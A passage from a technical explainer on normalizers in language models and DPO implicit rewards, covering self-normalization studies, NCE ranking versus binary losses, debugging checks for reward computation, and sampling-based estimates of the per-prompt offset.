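|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.97 | −0.18 | 2.29 | 267.6 | 243.4 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.52 | −0.19 | 3.03 | 150.9 | 145.2 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 1.98 | −0.15 | 3.77 | 100.1 | 97.7 |
| 650 | 0.37 | 2.31 | −0.17 | 4.36 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

All the models started with log Z near zero because of how Goldberger and Melamud set their initial scores. During ordinary training it drifted, reaching an average of 4.36 in the largest model. The two largest models predict equally well once their scores are normalized, but one model's raw scores are much more comparable across contexts than the other's. Suppose a word's true log-probability is 1 higher than that of a word in a different context. If log Z were normally distributed and unrelated to the true probabilities, the raw scores would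 put the two words in the wrong order about 3% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.37, and 38% of the time with a standard deviation of 2.31.

The mean of log Z is easy to correct. Goldberger and Melamud subtracted its validation-set value from every score. For the largest NCE model, this brought the mean on the Penn Treebank test set to −0.004 but left the spread at 0.35. They therefore consider the spread more important than the mean in practice.

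They also computed an "unnormalized perplexity" directly from the shifted raw scores. It came to 83.4 for this model, against a true perplexity of 83.7. The two can agree closely even when the scores in individual contexts are far off. Perplexity depends on the average log-score, so log Z affects it only through its mean, which the shift had removed. Another of their models had a spread of 0.74 on a second dataset, WikiText-2, and its two perplexities still agreed to within 2%.

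#### A bound on log Z

It is odd that the spread grew with model size, since larger models were better at predicting words. Goldberger and Melamud had proved a theorem that suggests the opposite. Let p(w|c) be the true probability of a word, and let the error of a raw score be its difference from log p(w|c). Then for any context,

`if  log( sum over w of p(w|c) × exp( |s(w,c) − log p(w|c)| ) ) ≤ ε,  then  |log Z(c)| ≤ ε`

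The proof starts by writing exp(s) as p × exp(error), so Z(c) is the average of exp(error) over the words that really follow the context. That average can't exceed the average of exp(|error|), which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Z(c) is at least the average error, which is at least −ε.

If every raw score is within 0.1 of the true log-probability, then log Z(c) is within 0.1 of zero. This theorem applies to raw scores, but the perplexities in the table come from normalized scores. A model's relative scores within each context can improve while its log Z(c) varies more across contexts, and its perplexity would reflect only the improvement. The converse of the theorem is false, because large errors in the raw scores can cancel and leave log Z(c) at exactly zero.

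#### Higher normalizers where the next word is obvious

The remaining variation was partly systematic. Goldberger and Melamud compared log Z(c) with the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of the next word and high when many words are plausible. For the largest NCE model, the correlation was −0.50 on the Penn Treebank and −0.53 on WikiText-2. The highest values of log Z came in contexts such as "The United", where the next word is almost certainly "States", so raw scores in such contexts are too high.

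A correlation of −0.50 means a straight-line correction for entropy would remove a quarter of the variance and reduce the spread from 0.37 to about 0.32. The correction wouldn't save any computation, because calculating the entropy requires the normalized probabilities. Goldberger and Melamud suggest that larger models have a wider spread partly because they make more of these near-certain predictions.

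Penalizing log Z during training reduced the spread more. With Devlin and colleagues' penalty and an alpha of 1, the largest softmax model had a spread of 0.18 and a perplexity of 86.3, slightly better than without the penalty. Raising alpha to 10 reduced the spread to 0.071 but increased perplexity to 99.5.

#### Sentence completion

Goldberger and Melamud tested whether this mattered in use on the Microsoft Sentence Completion Challenge, which has 1,040 sentences with a missing word and five candidates for each gap. They added up the word scores of each completed sentence and chose the candidate with the highest total. After five passes through the training data, the models' accuracies with exact normalization were between 51.0% and 51.9%. With raw scores, the NCE model gained 1.1 points, and two models trained with penalties lost 0.2 and 0.7 points. The ordinary softmax model lost 2.3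 points, or about 24 questions, which Goldberger and Melamud found surprisingly small.

The design of the task explains much of this. The five versions of a sentence are identical up to the gap, so the normalizers for every word up to and including the missing one are the same in all five and cancel when the totals are compared. After the gap, the contexts differ by only one word. All five versions are also the same length, so a constant error per word cancels too. The task resembles ranking several answers to one prompt, which is the least demanding of the four uses of an implicit reward. The small losses are therefore weak evidence about whether scores from unrelated contexts can be compared.

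### Predictions that resist self-normalization

Mnih and Teh's explanation, that a large model has parameters to spare, raises the question of what happens when it doesn't. Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models*, studied models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In one of their examples, the inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), there are two labels, +1 and −1, and the score of a label is

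`label × ( a × first input + b × second input ) + constant`

The normalizer for the three inputs depends on the sizes of a, b and a + b respectively. It is the same for all three only if those sizes are equal, which requires a and b both to be zero. The model is therefore self-normalized only when its weights are zero, in which case it has learned nothing and gives each label a 50% chance on every input.

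Approximate self-normalization costs less. Andreas and colleagues allow the log-normalizer to have a root-mean-square size of up to δ and ask how much average log-likelihood the model must give up. With plentiful data, the loss is at most

`( 1 − δ / (R × ‖η‖) ) × average KL( prediction || uniform )`

Here ‖η‖ is the length of the best-fitting weight vector without the restriction, and R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. If the model's predictions are all close to uniform, the KL divergence is small and so is the loss. At the other extreme, where every input has one clear best label, a different bound applies, and it falls exponentially as δ grows.

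Self-normalization is harder when a model must be nearly certain on some inputs and undecided on others. Andreas and colleagues construct a family of such models in which the variance of the log-normalizer grows with the square of the weight vector's length. Changing the weights without changing the predictions cannot remove this variance. In experiments on synthetic data, self-normalization reduced likelihood slightly when predictions were mostly uniform or mostly certain, and more in intermediate cases.

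Ordinary text contains this mixture. Few words are likely to follow "The United", while other contexts could continue in many ways. A deep network can adjust its level to the context better than these linear models can, but the entropy pattern that Goldberger and Melamud found suggests that it still adjusts incompletely. Prompts to a chat model vary in the same way, from arithmetic questions with one right answer to requests for a story.

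### Ranking and binary losses

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out what training must assume about the normalizers of models that predict an output y from an input x. They distinguish two forms of NCE. Both draw K noise outputs for each real one and use an adjusted score t(x,y), which is the output's score minus its log-probability under the noise distribution.

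The *ranking loss* asks which of the K + 1 outputs is the real one:

`−log( exp( t(x,y_real) ) / sum over all K + 1 outputs of exp( t(x,y) ) )`

The *binary loss* classifies every output by itself as real or noise, with probability

`P(real | x,y) = sigmoid( t(x,y) − γ − log K )`

where γ is one trainable constant shared by all inputs. Adding a number to every score for one input has no effect on the ranking loss, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It does change the binary loss.

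Ma and Collins prove that the ranking loss is consistent under a mild condition. Given enough data, it recovers the true probabilities if some setting of the parameters produces them after division by Z(x). The scores are still determined only up to a function of x, as rewards are under the Bradley-Terry model. For the binary loss, that setting must also make Z(x) the same for every input. This adds one condition per input, and a language model with a 10,000-word vocabulary has 100 million possible two-word contexts.

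They give an example of the problem with two equally common inputs and two outputs. The true output probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first input, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The model has one adjustable number for the first output given the first input and another shared by the other three combinations. Setting these numbers to 1 and 3 gives all the right probabilities after normalization, with normalizers of 4 and 6. The ranking loss finds this ratio. The binary loss fits absolute probabilities, so the shared number becomes the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. The ratio for the first input is then 3/7 instead of 1/3, and the estimated probability of its first output is 30% instead of 25%, an error that more data would not correct.

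A loss that trains absolute levels can make the relative scores less accurate when the model is too inflexible to get both right. In simulations with 100 to 400 inputs, the model trained with the binary loss had a KL divergence from the true distribution that grew with the number of inputs, from 0.19 to 0.26. Giving each input its own constant restores consistency but adds parameters to estimate. The error still grew with the number of inputs, while the ranking loss's error did not.

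Recurrent networks trained on real text behaved differently. On the Penn Treebank, with 1,600 noise samples, Ma and Collins's smallest network reached a perplexity of 104.8 with the binary loss, 110.6 with the ranking loss and 111.5 with maximum likelihood, and their largest reached 75.9, 77.5 and 78.4. Ma and Collins infer that these networks are flexible enough to absorb most of the variation in Z(x). Adding a penalty on (log Z)² to the ranking loss lowered its perplexity to 105.4 for the smallest network and 75.0 for the largest, so a well-chosen penalty on the levels can also help the relative scores. Goldberger and Melamud also found that a moderate penalty slightly improved perplexity and only a strong one made it much worse.

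### From next words to whole responses

Much of this also applies to preference training. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe a class of models that multiply a base distribution by the exponential of a score and divide by a normalizer. This class includes policies trained with a KL penalty, where the base is the reference model, the score is the reward divided by beta, and each prompt has its own normalizer Z(x).

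The losses also match. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss as the ranking form of NCE with a single noise sample, using the chosen response as data and the rejected response as noise. The derivation treats chosen responses as samples from the optimal policy, whereas developers often sample both responses from one model and let a judge pick the better one. But the algebra of the loss is the same, and adding the same constant to every score for a prompt still leaves the loss unchanged. NCA, a later loss for language models, instead applies the binary form of NCE to responses.

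The comparison fails because a policy's response probabilities are already normalized. They sum to 1 on every prompt, so applying Goldberger and Melamud's test to them would always give a mean and a spread of zero, even though the prompt offset varies between prompts.

| | Self-normalized language model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Available score | s(w,c) | beta log[ pi(y\|x) / pi_ref(y\|x) ] |
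| Wanted quantity | log p(w\|c) | r(x,y) |
| Score minus wanted quantity | log Z(c) | −beta log Z(x), for an optimal policy |
| Normalizer sums over | Words in the vocabulary | All possible responses |
| Difference after ideal training | Can be zero in every context | Still varies between prompts |

True log-probabilities have a common scale because probabilities sum to 1 in every context. Anyone training a self-normalized model therefore knows the right level in advance and can push the scores toward it with a penalty or noise samples. Rewards have no such constraint, so nobody knows the right offset for a prompt in advance.

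Measuring the offset is also much harder. Goldberger and Melamud could compute each normalizer exactly by adding up 10,000 or 33,000 terms. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^901 possible responses of 200 tokens, so the sum can only be estimated from samples. *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation* (2017) applied NCE to whole sentences, using noise sentences of varying lengths and learning an extra normalizing parameter with the rest of the model. But those sentences had no prompts, and a chat policy would need a different offset for every prompt, including ones it has never seen, the difficulty that led Mnih and Teh to abandon their hash table.

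The distinction between mean and spread still applies, with beta log Z(x) in place of log Z(c). In the earlier examples with a beta of 1, the offset was 1.143 for the egg question and 2.790 for the Paris question, giving a mean of 1.967 and a spread of 0.824. Adding the mean to every implicit reward raises "About ten minutes" to 2.824 and a plain "Paris" to 2.177. Both scores are now closer to their true rewards of 2 and 3, respectively, but they are still in the wrong order.

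## Computing the score and testing the computation

The normalization identity provides a way to check code that computes implicit rewards, though it doesn't help find the prompt offset. This code is short, and most mistakes in it produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. Checking the identity reveals some of these mistakes even when nobody knows the true rewards.

### From two checkpoints to one number

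The score adds up one difference for every token of the response, including the end token that marks where the response stops:

`implicit reward = beta × sum over tokens of [ log pi(token | prompt, earlier tokens) − log pi_ref(token | prompt, earlier tokens) ]`

**Choosing the reference model.** The reference must be the exact checkpoint, or saved set of weights, from which preference training started. This is often a model already fine-tuned on example conversations, and developers may not document which one they used. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the Qwen chat models were released as "trained with DPO" with no clear record of the reference. They tested reward models on pairs of answers where one is verifiably better. When they scored DPO models against a similar but wrong base model, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected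 from guessing.

A wrong reference adds a second log-ratio to the score, between the right reference and the wrong one. If someone uses the original pretrained model, for example, responses also score higher for whatever the example conversations taught, such as a polite opening.

**Formatting the prompt.** A chat template is the text that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Both models need the template used in preference training. If only the reference gets a malformed prompt, it assigns too little probability to most sensible replies, so their scores all rise. The excess tends to appear in the first few tokens, so printing each token's log-ratio helps. Scoring the token IDs that the sampler produced is also safer than tokenizing the text again, because the same text can split into tokens in several ways, each with its own probability.

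Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write the probability of a text as the product of its token probabilities and the probability of ending there. Code that omits the last factor computes the probability that a response *begins* with the text. This matters most when training has changed the length of responses. A policy that has learned to elaborate gives the end token a low probability after a one-line answer, so omitting that token makes the answer's score too high.

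Prompt tokens don't belong in the sum. Including them adds a second unknown offset for each prompt, which can't be detected from rankings of responses to the same prompt.

A response that was cut off by a length limit has no end token, and the code shouldn't add one. Its score is for an unfinished text and includes the soft value of what might have followed. Scoring scripts often have their own length limit, which can remove the end of a response or the start of a prompt without warning. A cluster of long responses with exactly the same token count is a sign of this truncation.

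A few tokens can dominate the sum. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*) found that after DPO, most of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. At a beta of 0.1, one such token lowers the implicit reward by 1. An extreme token therefore doesn't prove there is a bug, but its position is worth checking, because formatting errors show up at the start or end of the response.

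The log-ratio is the difference between two large, nearly equal totals, so small rounding errors in the totals can change it substantially. Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If the policy's total is −300.7 and the reference's is −303.2, bf16 rounds them to −300 and −304, and the log-ratio becomes 4 instead of 2.5. Taking the logarithms and adding them in 32-bit arithmetic prevents this.

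Rounding inside the network is harder to avoid. Training and inference software do the same arithmetic in different ways, so identical weights give slightly different probabilities. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, reports an average gap of 0.0122 per token for Qwen3-4B in bf16 and 0.0016 in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the bf16 gap for whole responses grew with length, and that fp16 made it about 24 times smaller. Errors of 0.0122 on each of 500 tokens would typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs were random, and to 6.1 if they all had the same sign. Running both models in the same software at the same precision keeps these differences out of the score.

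The saved file may not contain the model that people use. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compared the 32-bit weights kept by the optimizer with the bf16 copy that generated text in reinforcement learning runs. The average gap between them grew to between 0.10 and 0.45 per token, because rounding had discarded many small updates. In one run, the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of a set of programming problems, while the 32-bit weights solved 9.1%. Gao and Gao did not study DPO, but anyone scoring a policy should load it in the format it uses to generate text.

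A quick check is to load the reference model as both the policy and the reference, which should make every score zero. Repeating this with a different batch size for each copy shows how much numerical noise to expect. Batch size can matter a great deal. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an explicit reward model whose accuracy changed from 42.9% to 48.0% when the batch size went from 1 to 3.

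**Multiplying by beta.** A wrong beta shows up on fresh preference pairs, where the score gaps predict the wrong win rates. The identity can't detect it, because the test divides the score by the same beta. The loss's definition of the score is also worth checking. Im and colleagues' version of DPO, for instance, divides the log-ratio by the response's length. Training then fits the divided score to the labels, but only the undivided log-ratio obeys the identity.

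### Scores without a reference model

Using the policy's log-probability alone avoids the memory and time needed to run a second model, but it was less accurate for all 14 DPO models that Lambert and colleagues tested. Average accuracy was 74.5% with the reference model and 62.9% without it, and the losses varied widely across the benchmark's four sections.

| Section | Average change without the reference, in points | Range across the 14 models |
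|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle differences) | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |
| All four | −11.6 | −18.0 to −4.5 |

The average change in Chat is small because eleven models lost accuracy while the three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points. With a reference, the smallest Qwen model had scored 53.6% on this section, close to guessing. A wrong reference would produce this pattern, and Qwen's reference was undocumented, but the comparison can't confirm that explanation. In Reasoning, many pairs are programs that differ by one or two tokens. Scoring by the policy's probability alone probably works well there because language models already tend to give working code a higher probability than the same code with a bug.

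*RM-Bench* (2024) shows the same kind of loss. It varies the length and formatting of answers to make style a poor guide to quality. Its four DPO models, which share a 13-billion-parameter reference, scored between 57.5% and 62.1% with the reference and between 44.6% and 54.4% without it, with two of them below 50%.

In one mathematics test, however, omitting the reference made little difference. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used a DPO model to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem. For solutions written by Mistral 7B, the choice was correct 28.8% of the time with the reference and 27.8% without it. For solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 72.2% and 73.2%. The reference can therefore be unnecessary for ranking candidates from one generator on one kind of task. Such ranking is the least demanding use of the scores, and the result doesn't apply to their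 absolute level.

Without the reference model, the score is beta log pi(y|x). Dividing it by beta and exponentiating gives pi(y|x), which sums to 1 over all responses, but whose average over responses sampled from the reference model can be anything up to 1. The score is never positive, and it is zero only if the policy always gives that response. Long responses get very low scores whatever their quality.

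SimPO, a preference method that trains without a reference model, deals with length by using the average log-probability per token:

`SimPO score = ( beta / number of tokens ) × log pi(y|x)`

Dividing SimPO's reward by beta and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. These means don't form a probability distribution over responses, so they need not sum or average to 1. ORPO, which also uses no reference model, takes the same geometric mean p and compares the odds p / (1 − p), which have no fixed average either. The log-ratio between a SimPO or ORPO policy and the checkpoint it started from can still be computed and satisfies the identity, but it isn't the score that training fitted to the preferences.

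### Four answers that can be checked by hand

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "Yes" and "No", each with or without a full stop. The reference model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and adds a full stop half the time. The policy starts with "Yes" 90% of the time and adds a full stop 80% of the time. Both models always end the answer after a full stop. Beta is 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
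|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.6 | −0.051 |
| "Yes." | 0.30 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.088 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.230 |
| "No." | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 | −0.092 |

Weighting each ratio by its reference probability gives 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 1, as it should. The average implicit reward is −0.053 under the reference model and 0.042 under the policy, so both signs are right as well. Mistakes change the first average:

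| What the code does | Average over reference responses |
|---|---|
| Correct ratio | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the end token | 1.30 |
| Subtracts in the wrong order | 3.13 |
| Divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens | 0.84 |
| Leaves out the reference model | 0.29 |
| Uses SimPO's geometric mean | 0.51 |
| Uses ORPO's odds | 3.00 |
| Samples from a reference model that can't start with "No" | 1.50 |

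Leaving out the end token also changes the sign of a score. The policy starts with "Yes" 1.5 times as often as the reference does, but it stops there less often. With the end token included, the ratio is 0.6, so the bare "Yes" should get a negative score instead of a positive one.

The last row shows a common sampling mistake. Many chat systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of p. The samples then come from a different distribution than the one the code scores. If the sampler cuts off 2% of the probability at each of 200 steps, the responses it can still produce have a combined probability of less than 2% under the full model. Before comparing sampled probabilities with recomputed ones, Qi and colleagues turned top-p off and set the temperature to 1, so that it neither sharpened nor flattened the distribution. The tests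 here need the same settings.

### Half a billion samples

For ordinary responses, which are too numerous to list, the obvious test is to sample from the reference model and average the ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out what this costs. Applied here, their theorem requires a sample of roughly

`exp( KL( pi || pi_ref ) )`

responses, both to make the average reliable and to avoid a substantial chance of failure. They prove that fewer are not enough by considering the hardest quantity to estimate, which turns out to be the constant 1. That is exactly the average in the normalization identity.

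A difference of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token adds up to a KL divergence of 20 nats over 400 tokens. The test would need about e^20, or 485 million, responses for a single prompt. Nearly all of the average comes from responses typical of the policy, which have ratios around e^20, and the reference model hardly ever produces one.

A smaller sample makes correct code look broken. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 20, the probability ratios for a thousand reference responses typically average about 0.002 instead of 1. The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same sample and is also tiny. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the sample's own variance to judge whether such an estimate has converged.

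The figure of 485 million is approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem also accounts for how widely the log-ratio varies. In the normal example, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 6.3, so the required number could be several hundred times larger or smaller.

The test is practical when the two models are close. At a KL divergence of 1, again assuming normal log-ratios, the average of a thousand samples has a standard error of 0.08. An early checkpoint from the same training run may be close enough. The models may also be close enough over the first few tokens of each response. The test still works there because the identity also holds for openings of a fixed length, provided the code counts a response that ends sooner as finished.

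For a policy that has moved further from the reference, checking the sign of the average score takes much less computation. The average should be zero or negative on reference samples and zero or positive on policy samples. If the log-ratios are again normal and the KL divergence is 20, a hundred policy responses give an average log-ratio of 20 with a standard error of 0.6, so subtracting the log-probabilities in the wrong order would make the average clearly negative. The check misses most smaller errors because they don't change the sign.

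An estimator from Amini and colleagues can also check the size of the average log-ratio. It computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, at each position in a policy response and sums the results. The total is an unbiased estimate of the same KL divergence that the average log-ratio estimates, and its variance is never higher. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling noise, the token scores don't match the full distributions. The estimate also shows in advance whether the ratio test is practical.

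A simpler exact check needs only one position. After any fixed text, the code can compute the probability of every possible next token under each model and confirm that each model's probabilities sum to 1. This catches inference software that returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or that sets the least likely tokens to zero without rescaling the rest. If the software does rescale the rest, the sum is still 1, but the zeros show that tokens were removed.

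Tasks with short, fixed answers allow a complete check like the one for "Yes" and "No". For a multiple-choice question, one can compute the probability of each letter followed by the end token under both models, then group all other outputs together. The ratio for that group is its total probability under the policy divided by its total under the reference. The weighted average of the ratios is then 1 by construction, so the useful test is to sample from each model and check that the letters occur as often as computed. If the end token was omitted or the sampler has a cut-off, the counts won't match the computed probabilities.

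### Correct ratios and wrong rewards

Passing these tests shows that the code correctly computes the ratio between the two models it loaded, for the prompts it gave them, but not that they are the right models or prompts. The wrong reference model passes if the samples also come from it, because any model's probabilities sum to 1. A wrong chat template passes for the same reason. If the developers have published their training logs, recomputing the logged scores for a few training pairs checks the reference model, the template and beta together.

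Even when all of these are correct, the tests don't measure quality. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected labels throughout the dataset before training, the resulting policy would favor bad answers, but its implicit rewards would still satisfy the identity and have the right average signs.

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related score on real tasks. The score compares the probability of the same text with different hints in the prompt, so it is also a log-ratio between two language-model distributions, though not one trained by DPO. On competition mathematics, the hints were a helpful explanation and a misleading one, and the score was averaged over each solution. A correct solution outscored an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. On biology questions, with a different model and the correct answer as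 the hint, the figure was between 81% and 92%. Nguyen and colleagues could tell which score was useful only by comparing both with the correct answers.

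## Estimating the missing offset for each prompt

Even a correctly computed implicit reward lacks the prompt offset, beta log Z(x), and estimating it requires information from outside the policy and the reference model. Substituting the implicit reward for the unknown reward in the offset's formula gives zero on every prompt, because of the normalization identity.

One known reward per prompt is enough if the policy is optimal, since

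`prompt offset = r(x,y) − implicit reward of y`

for every response y. Real policies are not exactly optimal, so different responses to one prompt give different values, and an estimate based on a single response inherits that response's error.

### Centering within a prompt

Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't require estimating their shared offset, because it cancels. With a larger group, subtracting the group's average score from each score has the same effect. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train text-to-image models. The method generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them with an outside reward, and subtracts a weighted average from each reward. It centers the implicit rewards with the same weights, then trains the model to make them match the centered outside rewards. The offset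 cancels for any weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, the weighted average is the group's mean reward, and with all the weight on the best image, it is the highest reward.

The method performed competitively on tests of object composition and legible text, converged quickly, and led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward. But centering removes the offset without recovering it, so a centered score measures only how an answer compares with the average answer to the same prompt. In the earlier example, "About ten minutes" has a reward of 2 and a plain "Paris" has a reward of 3. The reference model's average reward is 0.9 on the egg question and 2.7 on the Paris question, so after centering the two answers score 1.1 and 0.3.

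Some tasks require an estimate of each prompt's offset. *Poolwise* applies "reference centering" to explicit reward models, subtracting one number per prompt before selecting from a pool of responses to many prompts. An audit on 378 prompts confirmed that this left the ranking of responses to every prompt unchanged.

### Anchor responses

Subtracting the score of one fixed response, the anchor, also cancels the offset:

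`implicit reward of y − implicit reward of anchor = r(x,y) − r(x,anchor)`

Scoring an anchor requires both models to score one more response per prompt. The results are comparable across prompts only if the anchor should get the same reward for every prompt. A stock reply such as "I can't help with that" can follow any prompt, but it should get a higher reward after a request for help with a crime than after a question about eggs.

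If the anchor is the worst answer to each question in the example, "About ten minutes" scores 2 and "Paris" scores 1, because the worst answers to the two questions have rewards of 0 and 2, respectively. Adding those rewards back gives the correct values, 2 and 3, but someone has to grade one anchor for every prompt.

The score also depends on the anchor's own probability. Policies A and B in the earlier likelihood displacement example had the same DPO loss, but with the unjudged response as the anchor, the chosen response would score above zero under Policy A and below zero under Policy B. Using a stock phrase that never appeared in the preference data as the anchor carries the same risk. Averaging over several anchors reduces the error from any one of them.

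Another option is to use a stronger model's answer to the same prompt as the anchor. *ImpRIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, does this with an explicit reward. It grades both models' answers the same way and gives the trained model a bonus equal to the margin by which its answer outscores the stronger model's. This anchor costs less than a human-written answer, but its level still varies because some prompts are harder for the stronger model too.

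### Averaging over reference samples

If an outside reward exists, such as a program that checks answers, one can draw N responses from the reference model and compute

`estimated offset = beta × log( average of exp( r(x,y_i) / beta ) )`

The rewards used for the estimate must already share a scale across prompts. An explicit reward model trained on preference pairs would carry its own arbitrary levels into the estimate. Anyone who can compute r for a new response can use r directly and doesn't need the estimate. It is therefore most useful during training, or when rewards exist for stored samples but are impractical to obtain for new ones.

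Estimating the offset from sampled responses fails when beta is small. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and beta is 0.1. The true offset is 1 / (2 × beta), or 5.0. The estimate is beta times the log of the average of exp(reward / beta) over the samples. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the estimate cannot exceed the highest sampled reward, which is about 3.2 in 1,000 draws. It also cannot be more than beta × log 1,000, or 0.69, below that reward, so it falls between about 2.5 and 3.2. The estimate is too low because nearly all of the true average comes from rewards near 10, and the reference model exceeds 10 only about once in 10^23 responses.

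Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem also applies here, with the optimal policy `pi*` as the target. The required sample size is roughly exp(KL(pi* || pi_ref)), and in the normal example the KL divergence is 1 / (2 × beta²).

| Beta | True offset | KL divergence | Approximate sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 270,000 |
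| 0.1 | 5.0 | 50 | 5 × 10^21 |

These sizes are approximate because the requirement also depends on how widely the log-ratio varies. At a beta of 0.1, the log-ratio between `pi*` and the reference model has a standard deviation of 10, so the last figure in the table could be wrong by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses a stricter signal-to-noise criterion and estimates the requirement at near 10^40 for the same example.

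Real rewards probably don't follow a normal curve out to ten standard deviations. If the grading scale stopped at 3.5, the offset would be below 3.5 and the estimate from 1,000 draws would be much closer to it. The sampled rewards would look the same in either case, so we can't tell from them how large the error is.

#### Pass/fail rewards

The estimate can also be poor when the reward is bounded. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reference model is correct once in 1,000 attempts, and beta is 0.1. Then Z is 0.001 × e^10 + 0.999, or 23.0, and the offset is 0.31. With 8 samples, all are wrong 99.2% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 0. If at least one is correct, the estimate is at least 0.79, so no sample of 8 gives an estimate close to 0.31.

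Here exp(KL) is about 620, but a sample of 620 responses would still contain no correct answer 54% of the time. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* gives a sharper criterion, which is that the estimate becomes reliable only when the sample is much larger than the probability ratio `pi* / pi_ref` for the responses `pi*` typically gives. That ratio is 957 for a correct answer, so a reliable estimate takes several thousand samples.

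*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the estimated Z(x) is also too low on average, even though the estimate itself is right on average. With bounded rewards, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N once N is large enough. In the pass/fail example it approaches 46/N, or about 0.005 for 10,000 samples. For 8 samples, 46/N would be 5.7, far more than the offset itself, so the 1/N rate doesn't apply yet.

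The bias is worst on prompts that the reference model rarely answers well, so it introduces a new difference between easy and hard prompts. A rough estimate can still help. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, the perfect answer had an implicit reward of 0.011 and the mediocre one 0.439. If seven of eight samples on the easy prompt are perfect, the estimated offset is 0.987, which raises the perfect answer's score to 0.998, close to its reward of 1. On the hard prompt, eight samples include no mediocre answer 92% of the time. The estimated offset is then 0, and the mediocre answer stays at 0.439 instead of rising to 0.6, but it now correctly ranks below the perfect answer.

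#### Logged responses

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) avoids new sampling by using the graded responses already in a dataset. For each prompt, it adds up pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r / beta) over those responses. But Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so the sum over a few distinct ones is always too small. Suppose every possible response has a reward of 0, which makes the true offset 0, and the dataset contains four responses of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 per token. Their sum is about 2 × 10^-60, and at a beta of 0.1 the estimated offset is −13.7. The estimate would also change with the length of the logged responses. The paper reports that its method trained better models than three other methods did, but good training results don't show that the estimated offsets were accurate.

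### Sampling from the policy instead

A trained policy gives high-reward responses more often than the reference model does, which makes it a better source of samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, writes out the general correction for a similar normalizer. The samples can come from any distribution that covers the necessary responses, as long as each term is divided by the probability of drawing it. For samples from the policy, this becomes

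`Z(x) = average over the policy's responses of exp( ( r − implicit reward ) / beta )`

If the policy is optimal, every term equals Z(x), so one response is enough. Otherwise, the required sample size depends on how far the policy is from `pi*`, rather than how far the reference model is from `pi*`.

Suppose training raises the success rate on the earlier problem from the reference model's 1 in 1,000 to 50%, without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones. Each correct answer sampled from the trained model then contributes 44.1 to the average, and each wrong one contributes 2.0. With eight samples, there is a 93% chance that two to six are correct, which gives an estimated offset between 0.25 and 0.35. This is far better than the estimate from eight reference samples, which is usually 0 or 0.79.

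*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of samples but averages r − implicit reward without the exponential. (Its formula divides everything by beta.) This average estimates the value of the training objective for the current policy, which is the prompt offset minus beta × KL( pi || pi* ). It is much less sensitive to rare responses, but it underestimates the offset unless the policy is optimal, and more samples do not correct this. Before training begins, it estimates the reference model's mean reward.

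### Training with an estimated offset

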